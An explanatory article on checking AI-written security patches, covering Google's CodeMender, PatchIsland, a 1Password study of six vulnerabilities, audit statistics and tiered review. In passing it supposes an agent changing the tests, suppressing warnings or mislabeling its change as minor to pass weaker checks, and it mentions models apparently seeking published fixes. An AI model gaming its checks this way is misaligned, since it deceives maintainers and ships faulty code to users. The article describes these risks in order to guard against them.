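Google's repair agent CodeMender uses a longer list of checks, which Popa and Flynn (2025) describe in *Introducing CodeMender*: static analysis, fuzzing, differential testing and SMT solvers (tools that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once). A language model also compares the original and modified code to look for lost functionality. At the time of publication, researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, and 72 fixes had gone into open-source projects.

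In July 2026, Google made CodeMender available in two settings. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a version for companies. This version runs an exploit in an isolated environment to confirm that the vulnerability is real. It then writes and tests a fix, uses a language model to check whether the fix disrupts existing functions, and leaves the final approval to a developer.

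The other version sends patches to open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing: Reducing maintainer burden with automated patches*, say that Google confirms that each patch compiles, stops the crash and doesn't fail any functionality tests. Claude Code's 20 wrong repairs had passed the same three kinds of check. Google engineers also review the patches, but only during the beta. Before ending that review, Google would need to know how many wrong patches the engineers catch, and none of the three announcements gives that figure.

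PatchIsland, the winning team's repair system, ran in the competition without human review. It builds the program, replays the PoC, runs the tests and submits the first patch that passes. Kim and colleagues reduce the risk of a bad patch by first running the agents most likely to write correct ones. The system keeps receiving crashes from the fuzzers after it submits a patch. If the old patch doesn't stop a new crash, an agent writes another patch, and the system merges the two if the new one also stops the earlier crashes. The system can therefore detect an incomplete patch after submitting it, but only if the fuzzers find an input that exposes it.

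### 1Password's test of six complex vulnerabilities

In August 2026, the security company 1Password published a study of how well ChatGPT-5.5 at medium effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort repaired six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were in open-source software including Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim, and each needed changes in several places. 1Password chose recent vulnerabilities so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

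Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, for a total of 6,480. 1Password excluded 400 in which the model appeared to look for the published fix. The results for the other 6,080, as updated on October 26, are in 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026):

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and preserved other behavior | 26.0% |
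| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. For a vulnerability in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, both models often neutralized certain characters in the user's input before passing it to an unsafe component. A proper repair would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

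The prompts deliberately varied in accuracy because a developer asking for a repair may have misunderstood the cause. With vetted, correct guidance, 31% of the patches were clean fixes, compared with 15% with wrong guidance. Earlier coverage gives a much higher figure for good guidance, such as the 65% in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

These percentages describe six difficult vulnerabilities, and the results varied widely among them. They are shares of all the patches analyzed, not just those that a project's checks had accepted, so the study estimates p in the earlier formula, the share of candidates that are correct, rather than the false discovery rate.

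1Password sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies see the risks of AI-written code. It released the patches and its testing software so others can check the results. After publication, some readers objected that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance.

Anthropic, which made one of the models and has its own interest in the matter, responded that patches are being generated faster than they are verified. It recommended running patches as well as reading them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers for now.

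In a May 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its program for finding vulnerabilities with AI, Anthropic said that progress on security is now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch" (quoted by 1Password). If such a program reported 5,000 vulnerabilities and each patch needed one hour of expert checking, the checking alone would take one person more than two years of full-time work.

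### Four questions about a patch

A project can divide this work into four questions. Each needs its own check, which must use something that didn't come from the repair.

| Question | Suitable check | What must differ from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Is the defect gone beyond the reported case? | Related inputs or attacks that the agent hasn't seen | The evidence, and preferably the model that searches for attacks |
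| Does the program still do what it should? | Tests of documented behavior, and a comparison with the original program on ordinary inputs | The source of the expected results |
| Is anything new broken? | The full test suite, and a scan with a tool other than the detector | The tool |
| Could the agent have changed the checks? | A rerun on a clean copy that the agent can't reach | The person or system in control of the checks |

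#### The defect beyond the reported case

Most projects have no rival teams to supply extra PoCs, but they can run a fuzzer on the unpatched program before the agent starts work. Shen and colleagues collected many related inputs by setting their fuzzers to continue after each crash. A project could give the agent some of the inputs it collects this way for diagnosis and withhold the rest.

If the report came from a static analyzer, the evidence withheld from the agent could be a working attack or a test of the unsafe behavior. If it came from a failing test, the project can write more tests of the same requirement. If the agent learns which withheld input its patch failed on, the project needs a new input to judge the next attempt.

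#### Intended behavior

Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 95.7% of agents' attempts on PatchBench caused no sanitizer errors on ordinary inputs, but only 75.5% produced the same output as the reference fix. Without the output comparison, the agents' measured solve rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher.

For a new bug, the project can compare the patched program with the original on inputs that the original handled correctly. A maintainer should write down the required result for the behavior that the patch is supposed to change, preferably before seeing the patch, and note the source of that requirement.

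A difference in output should lead to a review, but the project can immediately reject a patch that fails to build or still allows the original attack.

#### New faults

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a patch for the server program shadowsocks-libev added a `break` statement that made part of the encoding logic unreachable. Another, for the Linux system manager systemd, caused a leak by removing a call that frees memory. Both patches had passed the PoC replay and the functional tests.

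A project could catch the first mistake by recording which lines the tests run before and after the patch, then investigating any that no longer run. A leak detector could find the second. Neither check requires knowledge of the original vulnerability.

#### Control of the checks

The project should apply only the agent's submitted change to a clean copy of the code. The tests, build scripts and analyzer settings should come from a protected source. If the agent proposes changes to any of these, or adds a comment that suppresses a warning, a person should approve that part separately.

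A clean copy isn't enough on its own, because the patched code runs during the tests. If the same process also records the results, the patch could alter them. A safer harness runs the program in one process and compares its outputs in another that the program can't modify.

### Auditing a sample of accepted patches

Some wrong patches will pass all of these checks. Maintainers can estimate how many by examining a random sample of accepted patches much more thoroughly than usual.

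Let w be the share of accepted patches that are wrong. The chance that a random sample of n patches contains no wrong ones is

**(1 − w)^n**

If w, the share of accepted patches that are wrong, is 0.99%, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no wrong patches. An audit of 300 patches that finds none wrong therefore puts the 95% upper bound on w near 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of patches.

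| Patches audited, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the share wrong |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Shellphish's perfect record on 11 patches would be compatible with an error rate of up to 24% even if those patches had been a random sample. With a random sample of 300 patches, the upper bound falls to 1.0% if none are wrong, about 1.6% if one is wrong, and about 2.6% if three are wrong.

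The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong patch. If the audit catches only half of them, finding none in 300 puts the bound near 2% instead of 1%. That miss rate is realistic, since the best AI reviewer in the previous section accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. An audit should therefore combine new tests, an attempt to attack the program and a review by someone who knows the code.

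The bound also applies only to the mix of changes in the sample. Suppose 290 of the 300 patches fix style warnings and 10 fix security vulnerabilities. The overall bound is 1%, but the bound for the 10 security patches alone is 26%. A project that wants to rely on an agent for security repairs has to audit those separately. It should also start a new audit when it changes the model, the agent's instructions or the acceptance checks.

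A smaller audit of rejected patches is also useful, because an audit of accepted patches can't show whether the checks are rejecting good repairs.

### Tracking patches after merging

Some mistakes appear only when people use the program. A project can look for them by recording how often it reverts an agent's patch, reopens the original report or has to repair the same code again. It should also record the model, the agent's instructions and the checks passed for each patch. When one patch proves wrong, developers can find others that passed the same inadequate check.

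These records are easy to misread. Developers sometimes revert a correct patch because their plans have changed, so someone has to note the reason for each revert. Faults also take time to surface. The incomplete fix in plexus-utils went uncorrected for more than nine years. If a project merges 500 patches in January and finds five of them wrong by June, at least 1% were wrong, but the share could be much higher.

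Human-written changes provide a useful comparison. If a project reverts 2% of agents' patches and 2% of developers' patches within six months, the agents may be doing no worse. The comparison is fair only if both groups made similar changes and the project watched the results equally closely.

Tracking merged patches can't replace the checks before merging, because it finds a mistake only after it has reached users. But it can catch kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and each one can become a new test for later patches.

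### Are these requirements too expensive for minor fixes?

Many changes don't need the full set of checks. If an agent only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, nobody needs to fuzz the program for hours. If every small fix requires an expert review, developers may also stop reading carefully or leave useful fixes unmerged.

A rough calculation can help decide when a check is worth its cost. Suppose 10% of the patches that reach it are wrong, and it catches half of those. It then stops one wrong patch for every 20 it examines. If the check costs $2 per patch, it pays for itself when a wrong patch would do more than $40 of damage. A $100 expert review that also catches half of the wrong patches pays for itself when a wrong patch would do more than $2,000 of damage.

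By this measure, many automatic checks are cheap enough for ordinary changes. P2Patch's whole repair process, including its attacks, cost about $2 per vulnerability with Claude Haiku 4.5. Each attempt in 1Password's study cost between $2 and $3, including automatic validation. But 1Password points out that its figure excludes the cost of confirming that a patch is complete and preserves the intended behavior, which accounts for most of the expense of a careful review.

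The requirements can therefore increase with the harm that a wrong change could do:

| Possible harm | Example | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Little, and easy to undo | Wording in a help page | Clean build, existing tests and occasional audits |
| Moderate | A report that calculates sales totals | The above, plus held-out tests, a comparison with the original program and review by one developer |
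| Severe or hard to undo | Login checks, or code that reads untrusted files | The above, plus related attacks, a second analysis tool, review by a specialist and a gradual release |

For autofix, GitHub describes a rescan followed by one person's review. That may be enough for a low-risk alert, but not for an alert in code that handles passwords.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its possible harm. The severe vulnerability in plexus-utils was caused by a missing path separator. A project should classify changes by what the affected code does and how easy it is to withdraw a bad release. A website's operator can often restore the previous version in minutes, while a company may need months to update software inside medical devices. Someone other than the repair agent should set the category, since the agent could otherwise avoid stricter checks by labeling its own change as minor.

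Urgency is another reason to accept a patch with less evidence. If attackers are using an exploit, a patch that blocks only that exploit may be much better than waiting for a complete repair. The project can release the patch as a temporary measure but should keep the vulnerability report open until the remaining checks are finished.
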